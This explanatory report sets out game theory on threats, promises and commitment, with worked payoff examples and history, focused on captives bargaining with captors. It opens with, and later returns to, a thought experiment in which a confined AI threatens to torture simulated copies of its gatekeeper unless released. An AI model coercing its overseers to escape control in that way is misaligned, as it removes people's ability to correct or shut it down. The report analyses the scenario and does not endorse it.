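# Threats and promises in bargaining, and why a captive's threats are doubted

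## Threats, promises and captives: the basic terms

In one thought experiment, an artificial intelligence (AI) is confined to a computer and can only exchange messages with one person, its gatekeeper, who can release it or switch it off. The AI says that unless the gatekeeper lets it out, it will create millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper inside the computer and torture each of them for what will feel like a thousand years. It adds that every copy will remember having had this same conversation, and asks how the gatekeeper can be sure of not being a copy. Some of the difficulty is specific to computers and copies.

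When a captive threatens to do something terrible, the listener, who holds nearly all the power, has to decide whether to believe it. Much of this problem is familiar from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and much of the vocabulary for it goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that most game theorists of the 1950s worked with models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating. Those models left out who moves first, who knows what, and who can bind themselves to a course of action. He quotes two later game theorists, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with being the first to point out how important the ability to make a firm commitment is. A captive's bargaining position depends almost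 entirely on that ability.

### Warnings and threats

Everyday English uses "threat" for two different things. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if the shop opposite cuts its own is truthfully describing what he will want to do if that happens. Union leaders may also threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If the employer refuses, the strike will cost the members more than the few cents are worth, and the threat can no longer serve its purpose, which was to get the raise without striking. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, took the distinctive feature of such a threat to be that the person making it has no incentive to carry it out "either before the event or after".

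Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), proposed the word "warning" for statements like the shopkeeper's. A **warning** is a statement of what the speaker would want to do anyway if the other party acts in a certain way. A **threat** is a declared intention to harm someone if they refuse a demand, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. In Schelling's example, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat.

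Someone who hears a warning wonders whether the speaker is telling the truth about their own wishes, while someone who hears a threat may doubt it because they already know the speaker would not want to carry it out.

Schelling shows this with a small game in which the target moves first. If the target takes the option it likes best, the threatener can reply sensibly, which leaves the target with 2 and the threatener with 1, or spitefully, which leaves both with 0. The target's other option is worth only 1 to the target, but the threatener prefers it, so the threatener announces that it will reply spitefully unless the target takes that option. A target who believes the threat does so, because 1 is better than 0. A target who doesn't believe it takes the option it likes best, and the threatener then replies sensibly, because it would also rather have 1 than 0.

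A target who believes the threat gives way even if the spiteful reply would ruin the threatener, because the threatener's loss doesn't enter the target's calculation. Schelling used this against the view, common among game theorists at the time, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. He imagines a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out over his companion's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets it depends on whether the companion knows that he has arranged to have no choice, just as it would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs. Captives often have nothing to threaten with except something that would ruin them too. Schelling did loosen the claim a little for cases where there is some chance that the target will blunder and ignore even a firm threat. The threatener then has to consider that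 it may have to carry out the threat, so a large loss of its own becomes a reason not to make it.

### Commitment and credibility

The man at breakfast needs a way to leave himself no choice. A **commitment** is a step that restricts a person's later choices or changes what they will later want to choose. Schelling gives an example of each. A smoker who goes on holiday somewhere remote without cigarettes has removed the option of smoking. A dieter who bets a friend that he will keep to his diet can still eat cake, but he will lose the bet if he does.

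Someone who expects a threat to work may want to be bound to carry it out, even if they would hate doing so, because they do not expect to have to. Schelling observed that the more certain the harm is to follow a refusal, the less likely it is to happen, because the target gives way. Commitment also turns a threat into something close to a warning. Once threateners have changed their own incentives, they need only report those incentives truthfully, though they may still have trouble proving that the report is true.

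The **credibility** of a threat or promise is the probability that the target rationally assigns to its being carried out. Because the belief must be rational, a guard who hands over the keys in panic has not shown that the prisoner's threat was credible. A sincere threat may also lack credibility, since a captive may fully intend to carry it out but have no way of showing this. The target will also look for ways the threatener could later talk itself out of the commitment, and Schelling noted that any loophole the target can see makes the threat less credible.

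### Promises and assurances

A **promise** is a declared intention to do, or not do, something for the other party, which the promiser may later have reason to break. Schelling pointed to a company's legal "right" to be sued. This right is useful because a company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money, since no lender could force it to repay. A promise works when its recipient can enforce it, and the recipient may also choose to release the promiser from it. A threat would fail if its target had that power of release, because the target would use it immediately.

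In one of his examples, a kidnapper has changed his mind and would like to free his prisoner, but only if he could be sure that the prisoner would not inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, and both want the promise to hold. They may still find no way to make it binding, because once freed, the prisoner has every reason to go to the police.

A threat contains a promise, called an **assurance**, that the harm will not follow if the target complies. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote that the threat of pain is not enough by itself; the victim also needs a "corresponding assurance", perhaps unspoken, that complying will avoid the pain. He added that certain death may stun a person but gives them no choice to make. The boxed AI gives an implicit assurance that it will not torture the copies if it is released.

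A cruel person is therefore poorly placed to make threats. The target will readily believe that someone who visibly enjoys hurting people will do so if refused, but such a person might well hurt the target even after the target complies. Schelling made the same point about two enemies with wholly opposed interests, arguing that if the other side's pain were our greatest delight, we would simply inflict it, and there would be nothing to bargain over.

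### What makes a party a captive

A **captive** is a party whose opponent controls its means of action, its communication and its release. Most writing about hostages deals with the captor's threats, but this report deals with threats the captive makes to the captor. The gatekeeper's AI fits the definition closely, since the gatekeeper decides whether the AI keeps running, reads everything it sends and can let it out. Human captors usually have less complete control, and a captive with no means of action at all would have nothing to threaten with.

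Schelling illustrates what each kind of control does with a hold-up in which one man with a gun and six bullets holds twenty men for robbery or ransom. The twenty could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six men and could agree on which six. They could beat him without any loss if they could visibly commit themselves to rushing him and also to sparing his life once they had caught him. This combines a threat with an assurance, and the gunman can attack either part. The captives cannot agree on a threat if he can credibly threaten to shoot any two who talk together, and they cannot communicate one if he understands only a foreign language. He can also announce that he will shoot whoever moves first, so that no one wants to begin.

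The gunman may also doubt the assurance, because once he gives up his weapon he is at the mercy of twenty angry men who can identify him and testify against him. A promise of immunity may not persuade him, and they may have to let him leave with a hostage. If he can show them that he could not believe any promise they made, he also deters their threat, since making it would gain them nothing.

### When a target should comply

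Four quantities are enough to state this as a rule. Let D be the target's loss from complying and H the harm threatened, both in the same units and as the target values them. If the harm would fall on other people, as it would if the gatekeeper is not a copy, H is how bad the target considers that harm to be. Let p be the probability that the harm follows a refusal, and q the probability that it follows compliance.

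A target who refuses expects to lose p times H. A target who complies pays D for certain and still runs the risk that the threatener does the harm anyway, which adds q times H. Complying is therefore the cheaper course when

D + qH < pH

and moving qH to the other side gives

(p − q)H > D.

A target who weighs only the present case should comply only if this condition holds. Here p is the credibility of the threat and 1 − q is the credibility of the assurance, so a higher q means a less credible assurance.

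Take D = 10, H = 100 and p = 0.3. If the target trusts the assurance fairly well, with q = 0.05, the left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which exceeds 10, so the target complies. If q is 0.25, the left side falls to 5 and the target refuses, although the threat is just as credible. The tipping point is q = 0.2. Two further cases with the same D and H show how little the target's choice depends on p alone.

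| p | q | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | (p − q)H | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 15 | 25 | comply |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 30 | 35 | 5 | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 90 | 95 | 5 | refuse |
| 0.15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 15 | comply |

In the third row, the target is nearly certain that the threatener will act but still refuses. In the last row, the target thinks the threat is very probably empty but complies, because the harm is ten times the price and paying removes the risk entirely. Doubt that the threatener will act is therefore not enough reason by itself to refuse.

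The WannaCry attack of May 2017 seems close to the third row. Criminals linked to North Korea released a program that encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for their return. Victims had little reason to doubt the harm that would follow refusal, since their files were already locked. But the attackers gave them no reason to think that payment would unlock anything, and made little effort to restore the files of those who paid. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion between states, reports that only about three hundred victims had paid after a week, just over 0.1 percent. The missing assurance can't be the only reason so few paid, since some owners presumably had backups or nothing on the disk worth $300. The chapter's wider findings on ransomware also fit the rule. Victims pay more readily when the ransom is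 small or an insurer covers it, which lowers D, and when they urgently need the data, as a hospital does, which raises H.

The rule deliberately leaves out what other potential threateners learn from watching the target give in, so a target who expects many more threats may have good reason to refuse even when the inequality favours complying. If the same threatener is likely to make a second demand, the target must count that too, as a higher D.

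Captivity can affect both probabilities. A captor who controls the captive's means of action may be able to prevent the harm, or may doubt that the captive could cause it, and either lowers p. Complying often means releasing the captive, and the captor then loses the power to hold them to the assurance, so q may rise. Both changes favour refusal. But the gunman's twenty captives could still have beaten him, and a captive with nothing left to lose might be more willing than a free person to carry out a ruinous threat. This leaves open how far a target may discount a threat because a captive makes it.

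## How a threat becomes believable

Even a threatener who is free to act has no incentive to carry out the threat after a refusal, as with the union leaders and their costly strike. A small game with numbers shows how this makes a threat hard to believe and what it takes to make it believable.

### Demanding 40 and threatening 100

A threatener demands 40 from a target, who either pays or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the harm, which costs the target 100 and the threatener 10, or does nothing. For simplicity, the target knows that paying will prevent the harm.

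| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target pays | +40 | −40 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does the harm | −10 | −100 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by **backward induction**. They work out what would be best for the player who moves last, then use that to work out the move before. Here the threatener moves last. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 10 by doing the harm and nothing by dropping the matter, so it drops the matter. The target can work this out too, so it refuses. The threat is empty, and raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the threatener would still lose 10 and gain nothing by carrying it out.

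Now suppose that before making its demand, the threatener arranges to lose 15 if the target refuses and the threatener then backs down. Its payoff in the last row falls from 0 to −15. After a refusal, it would lose 10 by doing the harm and 15 by backing down, so it would do the harm. The target now loses 40 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, so it pays. The threatener collects 40 and avoids both losses. Any penalty above 10 would make the threat believable, but with a penalty of 9 the threatener would still back down after a refusal, and would lose 9.

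A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. In the original game, without the penalty, "pay" and "do the harm if the target refuses" form a Nash equilibrium. The target would rather lose 40 than 100, and the threatener loses nothing by planning a harm it doesn't expect to carry out. But the threat isn't believable, because the threatener would abandon the plan if the target did refuse.

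A **subgame** is the rest of a game from a point at which the players know what has happened so far. A **subgame-perfect equilibrium** is a set of plans that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. In the original game, the subgame after a refusal is a single choice between −10 and 0, so a plan to choose −10 is not an equilibrium there. The penalty replaces the 0 with −15, which makes the same plan an equilibrium.

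The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in a 1965 paper. Econlib, an online economics library, quotes him as saying later that he hadn't suspected people would cite the paper almost exclusively for this definition.

### Stakes, agents and burned bridges

The penalty of 15 needs a source. Schelling imagines a man who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off, so he can truthfully tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit.

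Schelling also saw that the seller can defeat the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, since the bet pays nothing if the sale closes at $16,000 or falls through. The penalty in the threat game can fail in the same way. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 10 by doing the harm, and the holder of the bet would then receive nothing, so both do better if the holder cancels the bet for a payment of 5. A target who foresees that deal will refuse to pay. A money stake therefore needs a third party whom nobody can reach in time, or one with its own reason never to renegotiate. Schelling suggested firms that specialise in holding such contracts and would lose their business if they ever renegotiated one.

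People more often stake their reputation. A union that deals with many employers can announce its demand so publicly that any retreat would weaken its position in every later negotiation. This works only if an audience learns both what the threatener demanded and what happened in the end. If either stays secret, the threatener can back down without hurting its reputation, so a target may try to keep the dispute private. The audience can also be the target itself, if the two will meet again and the threatener wants to be believed next time.

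A threatener can instead hand the decision to someone who won't mind carrying out the threat. In the game above, an agent who earns a fee for doing the harm and bears none of the cost of 10 would do it. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to keep up for the next accident. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on threats between states, mentions Cold War proposals to give West Germany control of NATO nuclear weapons, on the reasoning that Germans would be readier than Americans to use them against an army invading Germany.

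Delegating a threat makes it believable only if the threatener can't call the agent back and the target believes this. Slantchev points out that a ruler used to absolute power may think an American president can overrule Congress. The constraint is then real but doesn't deter the ruler, and the two sides end up in conflict anyway. A machine is the most reliable agent in one way, because no one can talk it out of carrying out the threat. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a device that will poison the whole atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on its territory, but it hasn't yet told the Americans, so the device deters no one. Such a machine also can't recognise a false alarm.

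The simplest commitment is to destroy one's own means of retreat. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which deals with accidents that one party could still have prevented after the other no longer could. A threatener wants the target to have the last chance to prevent harm. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver knows it, the second has to give way. Someone who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off may deter attackers better than someone who can choose whether to set them off.

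Slantchev gives a numerical example in which two sides in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers the reasonable prediction, each side escalates with probability one fifth and loses 0.2 on average. If one side can first burn the bridge behind it, so that it cannot back down, its opponent must choose between losing 5 by escalating and losing 1 by giving way. The opponent gives way, and the side that burned its bridge gains 1. It follows that a side should leave its opponent a way to retreat. Slantchev notes that the Trojans in the *Iliad* keep trying to burn the Greek invaders' ships, without which the Greeks could not have gone home.

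Burning a bridge can make a threat believable without a third party or future dealings, but the target has to see it happen and see that no one can undo it. It also has to happen before the target makes a commitment of its own. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter. A signature binds the writer at once, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before reading the other's letter, leaving them bound to incompatible positions.

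### Small steps

Some threats are too painful for the threatener to carry out all at once. Schelling's example is foreign aid. A donor that threatens to end all aid if the recipient misuses any of it may not be believed, since ending it would hurt both governments. A small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few cuts will convince it without much damage. The donor has an obvious motive to make the first cuts, because they make the threat of later cuts believable.

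Both the offence and the punishment have to be divisible for this to work. If they aren't, the threatener may be able to start a mild punishment that worsens with time. Schelling remarks that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. A gradual punishment also helps with demands that the target do something, such as hand over money or open a door. Slantchev argues that such a demand needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can keep putting it off without ever refusing. If the punishment is already under way, the target suffers each day it delays.

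But the threatener has no reason to punish a refusal of its last demand. Suppose that the threatener in the first game makes ten demands of 4, one after another, and each time threatens a harm of 10 that would leave it 1 worse off if it carried out the threat. It has a motive to punish a refusal of the first demand, because nine more are still to come. After the tenth there are none, so punishing would lose it 1 and gain it nothing, and the target knows this. Punishing a refusal of the ninth demand then can't affect the tenth, so the threatener has no reason to punish that one either. The same argument applies to each earlier demand, back to the first.

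### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) made this difficulty famous. A company has a shop in each of several towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens, the company can share the market, which is better for it in that town alone, or start a price war, which hurts both. By backward induction, the company never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. In the last town no later rival is watching, so the company shares the market whatever it has done before, and the rival opens. A price war in the second-last town therefore couldn't deter the last rival, so the company shares there too, and the rival, knowing this, opens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

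If this is right, no one can gain a reputation for carrying out threats when everyone knows how many occasions there will be. Selten did not think people would behave this way. He called the conflict between plausible behaviour and the theory a paradox, and he wrote in an earlier, 1974 version of the paper that explaining what people do seems to need a theory of limited rationality.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the result to one assumption, that Selten's rivals are all certain the company prefers to share, certain that the others are certain, and so on without end. A rival who has watched the company fight in every earlier town must still expect it to share in the next one, because nothing the company does can weaken that certainty. Robert Rosenthal had already proposed that players should instead assign probabilities to each other's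 later moves.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, replaced the certainty with a small doubt. The rivals think the company may be an unusual kind that likes price wars and always fights. This gives an ordinary company a reason to fight too, because the first time it shares a market, it proves that it is ordinary, and every later rival opens a shop. In one example, the rivals start with a 10 percent suspicion that the company is the fighting kind, and a rival would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from a shared market. Every rival then stays away until only three towns are left, so with a hundred towns, an ordinary company would keep the first 97 to itself without fighting a single price war.

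Milgrom and Roberts reached much the same result with a different doubt, that the company might be following a fixed rule such as "always fight". They also found that a reputation is worth more, and that a company will bear higher costs to get one, when there are more occasions to use it. They cite the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new competitors, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later competitors.

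Kreps and Wilson's model fits the threat game exactly. Let s be the probability that the threatener is the kind who always carries out the threat if refused. With only one target, an ordinary threatener would back down, so the target expects to lose 100 × s by refusing and 40 by paying. The target therefore pays when s exceeds 0.4.

When a threatener faces two targets in turn, and the second sees what happened to the first, a smaller suspicion that the threatener is the dangerous kind is enough to make the threat believable. Suppose that s is below 0.4 and the first target refuses. The only stable behaviour is for an ordinary threatener to do the harm sometimes, just often enough that a second target who has seen it puts the chance of the dangerous kind at exactly 0.4 and is indifferent between paying and refusing. If an ordinary threatener always did the harm, the second target would learn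 nothing from it and would refuse too, so the harm would be wasted. If an ordinary threatener never did it, the second target would take any harm as proof of the dangerous kind and pay 40, so an ordinary threatener would gain by spending 10 to do the harm.

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, that chance is s divided by the total probability that harm follows the first refusal. If the chance equals 0.4, the total probability is s/0.4. The first target pays if this total exceeds 0.4, that is, when s is above 0.16. Each further target multiplies the threshold for s by 0.4 again.

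| Targets left, counting the present one | Suspicion above which the present target pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

A threatener that faces many targets in turn can succeed even if they have only a very small suspicion that it is the dangerous kind, as long as each target hears what happened to the others. A threatener that will make only one threat, as a prisoner with one guard may, needs its target to see a 40 percent chance that it is the dangerous kind.

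This is also why looking unreasonable can help. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. But a reasonable person has a reason to fake this look, and a target who knows that will discount it. Slantchev recounts that President Nixon thought it would help if the Soviet Union and North Vietnam believed he was "out of control" and might use nuclear weapons, but says that this did not work.

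### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's last device suits threats that would ruin the threatener along with the target. As a rule, someone who says "I may do it" has admitted to having a choice, and the target can guess how they will choose. Schelling found an exception when the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. If one of two people in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row, because the person rocking it no longer fully controls whether they drown.

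A threat of this kind can be worth making when a threat of certain harm isn't. In the first game, suppose the threatener loses 1,000 instead of 10 if it carries out the harm, and there is a 5 percent chance that the target will refuse regardless, perhaps because it never receives the message. Committing to certain harm then has an expected gain of 38 (40 with probability 0.95) and an expected loss of 50 (1,000 with probability 0.05), so the threatener would do better to make no threat. If it can arrange for a refusal to bring only a 50 percent chance of harm, its expected loss falls to 25, leaving a net expected gain of 13. The target still pays, because a 50 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 50, which is more than the payment of 40. Schelling derived the general rule that the threatener should set the chance of harm just high enough to make the target comply, which is just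 above 40 percent in this game.

The chance of disaster has to be real, and the target must be able to see it. Schelling pictures a box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and starts a world war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner has set it to run until the target complies and can't stop it before then. The daily risk has to be low, because the owner faces it too and the target needs time to give in. At 1 percent a week, a target that holds out for ten weeks exposes both sides to a total risk of nearly 10 percent.

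Schelling thought that in disputes between governments, false alarms, misunderstandings and hasty decisions take the place of the roulette wheel, and that they become more likely as a crisis gets worse. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where either side may slip and drag the other along, and nobody knows exactly how great the danger is at any point. Troops too few to win a local war may still deter an attack, because any fighting makes a much larger war somewhat more likely.

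A threat to create a risk of harm also remains believable after the target defies it. If the threatener creates the risk and no harm results, the target learns very little, much as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer. But if the threatener promised certain harm and does nothing when the target refuses to pay, the target learns that the promise was false.

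### When a threat is too large

A threatener who is believed doesn't have to carry out the threat. Schelling thought that, for deterrence, a threat is too large only if its size makes it less credible. Threatening atomic destruction over a small misdemeanour would be excessive, but it wouldn't harm the threatener's purpose unless the target found it "too awful to be real" and ignored it. This assumes that the threat won't misfire.

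The rule for when a target should comply determines how much credibility a larger threat can lose and still be more effective than a smaller one. Raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 lowers the probability above which the target pays from 0.4 to 0.04. Raising the stakes tenfold therefore helps the threatener only if the target's belief falls by less than a factor of ten. If the target would have put the chance of the smaller threat being carried out at 0.5 but puts the chance for the larger one at 0.03, the larger threat fails where the smaller one would have got the money.

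## Why a threat needs a promise, and why a captive's promise is hard to trust

A threatener can convince its target that refusal will certainly bring harm and still gain nothing. Schelling described a game in which this happens. The target first resists a demand or complies with it, and the threatener then chooses whether to harm the target. Schelling drew the outcomes as points on a graph. These made-up numbers rank the outcomes for each player in the same order as his graph.

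| Target | Threatener | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| resists | does no harm | 3 | 1 |
| resists | does the harm | 1 | 0 |
| complies | does no harm | 2 | 2 |
| complies | does the harm | 0 | 3 |

A threatener that can't commit itself to anything will spare a target who resists, because it then gets 1 instead of 0, and harm a target who complies, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The target therefore resists and gets 3. Suppose the threatener commits itself only to harming a target who resists. Resisting is then worth 1 to the target, but complying is still worth 0, because the threatener would still harm a target who complies. The target therefore still resists, and the threatener has to carry out its threat and gets 0, when it would have got 1 by making no threat.

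In the compliance rule, p and q are both 1 here, so the target would not comply, however large H is. It complies only if the threatener also commits to sparing those who comply, and then both get 2. Schelling noted that the threatener has to commit itself, in both cases, to the opposite of what it would otherwise do.

People who make threats often have ordinary reasons to harm someone who has complied. A robber who has the money may want to silence the only witness, and a blackmailer who has collected once may want to collect again. When a captive demands release, the captor must also worry that complying means giving up control over the person whose promise he is relying on.

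### The kidnapper and his prisoner

Schelling's kidnapper has this worry even though nobody is threatening him. He would gladly free his prisoner if he could be sure the man would stay silent. Suppose that if the captivity continues, the kidnapper loses 50 and the prisoner loses 100. If the prisoner goes free and says nothing, neither loses anything. If he goes free and informs, the kidnapper loses 100 and the prisoner gains 10 from seeing him punished. Once free, the prisoner will inform because he gains by it. The kidnapper foresees this and keeps him captive, and the prisoner loses 100 because he can't commit to giving up a later gain of 10.

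Schelling suggests that the prisoner give the kidnapper a way to blackmail him. The prisoner can confess to a past act that he wants kept secret or, if there is none, commit one in front of the kidnapper. Suppose that he would gain 10 by informing and lose 30 if the secret came out. Informing would now leave him 20 worse off, while silence would leave him no worse off, so he will keep his word and the kidnapper can let him go. Any secret is enough if he would lose more than 10 from its exposure.

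The remedy works because the kidnapper will still know the secret after the prisoner is free. If he were arrested, he would have little reason to keep it to himself, and he might trade it for a shorter sentence. He could also use it to demand money from the freed prisoner. But the prisoner could still go to the police, and if the kidnapper exposed him, he would lose his reason for staying silent. A crime the prisoner commits during captivity may be a weaker guarantee than an old one, since a court may excuse what he did under duress.

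A company can make a believable promise without a guilty secret, because its "right" to be sued already gives others a hold over it. Schelling also gave examples of parties who can't bind themselves in this way. A union may have no legal way to commit to not striking. A contractor with no assets can't pay damages if he loses in court, and if the law doesn't imprison debtors, his customers have no hold over him.

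A captive is in much the same position as the contractor. He may own things elsewhere, but he needs a way to put them at risk that still works after he leaves. A lender can go to court as easily after handing over the money as before, but a captor who releases his captive gives up the power to enforce the promise just when it starts to matter.

For promises in general, Schelling suggested breaking a large exchange into small ones. Two people might each be willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same, but whoever pays first risks a million on the other's good faith. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. A captor can do something similar up to a point, by letting a prisoner into the yard and later into the town. But at some step the captor can no longer fetch the prisoner back, and that step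 carries nearly all the risk.

The boxed AI's promise not to torture the copies might be fairly easy to believe, since torturing them would presumably gain a free AI nothing. But the gatekeeper also has to consider what else the AI might do once nobody can switch it off. If it promises to behave well in general and then doesn't, the damage counts toward D, the cost of complying, rather than toward q. So the gatekeeper could completely trust the promise about the copies and still have an excellent reason to refuse.

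### When power is about to shift

Political scientists have used the same difficulty to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys lives and wealth and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the **commitment problem**, in which both sides may prefer a settlement to war, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

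Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 10. State A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 today, but State B is growing, and in ten years A's chance will be only 0.3. By fighting now, A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and B can expect 20. Both would do better under a permanent settlement that gave A 65 and B 35. But in ten years B could expect 60 from a war, so it would no longer accept 35, and A could keep at most 40. If A cares enough about what happens after those ten years, it attacks now, even though neither state has lied or misjudged the other's strength.

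A captor deciding whether to release a captive is in A's position, except that power shifts instantly and the captor causes the shift himself.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to a future in which the United States could develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival states. Those rivals might attack before that happens, so the United States would have reason to convince them that it would not use the AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest distinguish two ways to make this promise believable. A costly signal is an action whose cost reveals something about the promiser's intentions or changes its incentives. A "foreclosure guarantee" is a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible.

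Many costly signals of good intentions are surprisingly weak. To show that it means well, a state might pay a large sum it can never recover, but a state that secretly plans to crush its rivals would pay too, because it has even more to gain from keeping them calm until it is strong enough. Likewise, a prisoner who plans revenge has at least as much reason to be polite until his release as one who means to go home quietly.

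A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is more likely to work, but it has to be larger than what the state would gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be enough, since a state that dominates all others may stop caring what they think. They consider placing American computer chips in another country, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a loss that looks huge today might be trivial once powerful AI had made the United States far richer, and the United States might also be able to seize the chips by force. A government that sincerely promises restraint may also change its intentions, because it may have different leaders by the time it has the power to do as it likes, or because so much power may change the leaders it already has.

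Foreclosure guarantees remove the option of breaking a promise, so the other side doesn't have to predict what the promiser will want later. Patell and Guest's examples include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A blindfold does something similar in a kidnapping. If the prisoner has never seen the kidnapper's face and has no idea where he was held, the kidnapper has much less need of a promise. But the other side still has to check that the option is really gone. A kidnapper can't be certain that the blindfold never slipped. Rival states would have to satisfy themselves that the AI systems they knew about could not or would not help to crush them, and that the United States had no secret ones.

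Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is sure the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier if its rivals are uncertain. The rivals need only enough confidence in that restraint to see war as the worse choice. Likewise, a captor can accept some risk of betrayal if keeping the captive is expensive or dangerous.

### Whether a coerced promise binds

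A captive who wants to be believed might insist that they keep their promises. The captor may still wonder whether even an honest person would feel bound by a promise made under threat.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a promise made out of fear is binding unless a law forbids the promiser to keep it. In his view, someone who promises a ransom to save his life has agreed to exchange money for his life. Prisoners of war whose captors trust them to pay a ransom must therefore pay it, and even someone who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him. Hobbes held this view partly because he thought that people submit to governments out of fear. If fear cancelled promises, nobody would have a duty to obey any government.

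The Roman statesman Cicero thought that an oath to a lawful enemy was binding but an oath to pirates was not. In *On Duties*, he held that someone who swears to pay pirates a ransom and then doesn't pay commits no perjury, because a pirate is everyone's enemy and has no claim to good faith. He praised the captured general Regulus, whom Carthage sent to Rome to negotiate an exchange of prisoners after he swore to return if he failed. According to the story, which many historians doubt, Regulus advised the Senate to refuse the exchange and went back to be tortured to death.

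Even if Hobbes was right, the captor may not be much reassured. Hobbes himself wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He thought that where no power can enforce an agreement, the side that performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and a captor who releases a captive in return for a promise is performing first.

Modern contract law gives captives more protection. In English and American law, someone who agreed to a contract because a wrongful threat left them no reasonable alternative can generally cancel it. Lawyers call such a contract voidable, which means it stands unless the victim cancels it.

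This protection works against a captive who wants to be believed. Suppose Schelling's prisoner offers to sign a contract under which he will owe the kidnapper a fortune if he ever informs. The penalty is far more than the 10 he would gain by informing, so it would deter him if it were enforceable, but the kidnapper knows that a court would let the prisoner cancel the contract. The prisoner can't solve this by giving up his right to cancel, since he would be giving it up under the same threat.

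The law has a good reason for not enforcing a captive's promises. Schelling observed that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion. Under a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how he voted, which makes it harder for him to sell his vote but also keeps anyone from frightening him into voting a particular way. If courts enforced ransom promises, existing captives could buy their freedom more easily, but kidnappers would have more reason to take captives. Britain faced this choice with eighteenth-century privateers, which were private ships licensed to seize enemy merchant vessels. Privateers often released a captured ship in return for a written promise of ransom and kept one of its officers hostage until the owners paid. In 1782, Parliament prohibited such agreements for captured British ships, although this left some captains with no way to buy back their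 vessels.

### Prisoners of war on parole

Armies have sometimes released captives in return for a promise. A prisoner of war on **parole** usually promised not to fight again until his side had formally exchanged him for a prisoner it held. Some captors instead let officers live in a town the captors held if they promised not to leave it.

Honour was part of the reason. Officers on both sides of a European war often thought of themselves as members of one profession, and one who broke his parole could lose his colleagues' respect. But captors also had more practical reasons to trust a parole. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, prescribed death for a prisoner who broke his parole and was captured again. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade a government to demand or accept any service from its own soldiers that would break their parole. A captor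 kept some power over a released prisoner's side while he held more of its men, because he might refuse them parole if earlier prisoners broke their word. This gave governments a reason to respect such rules.

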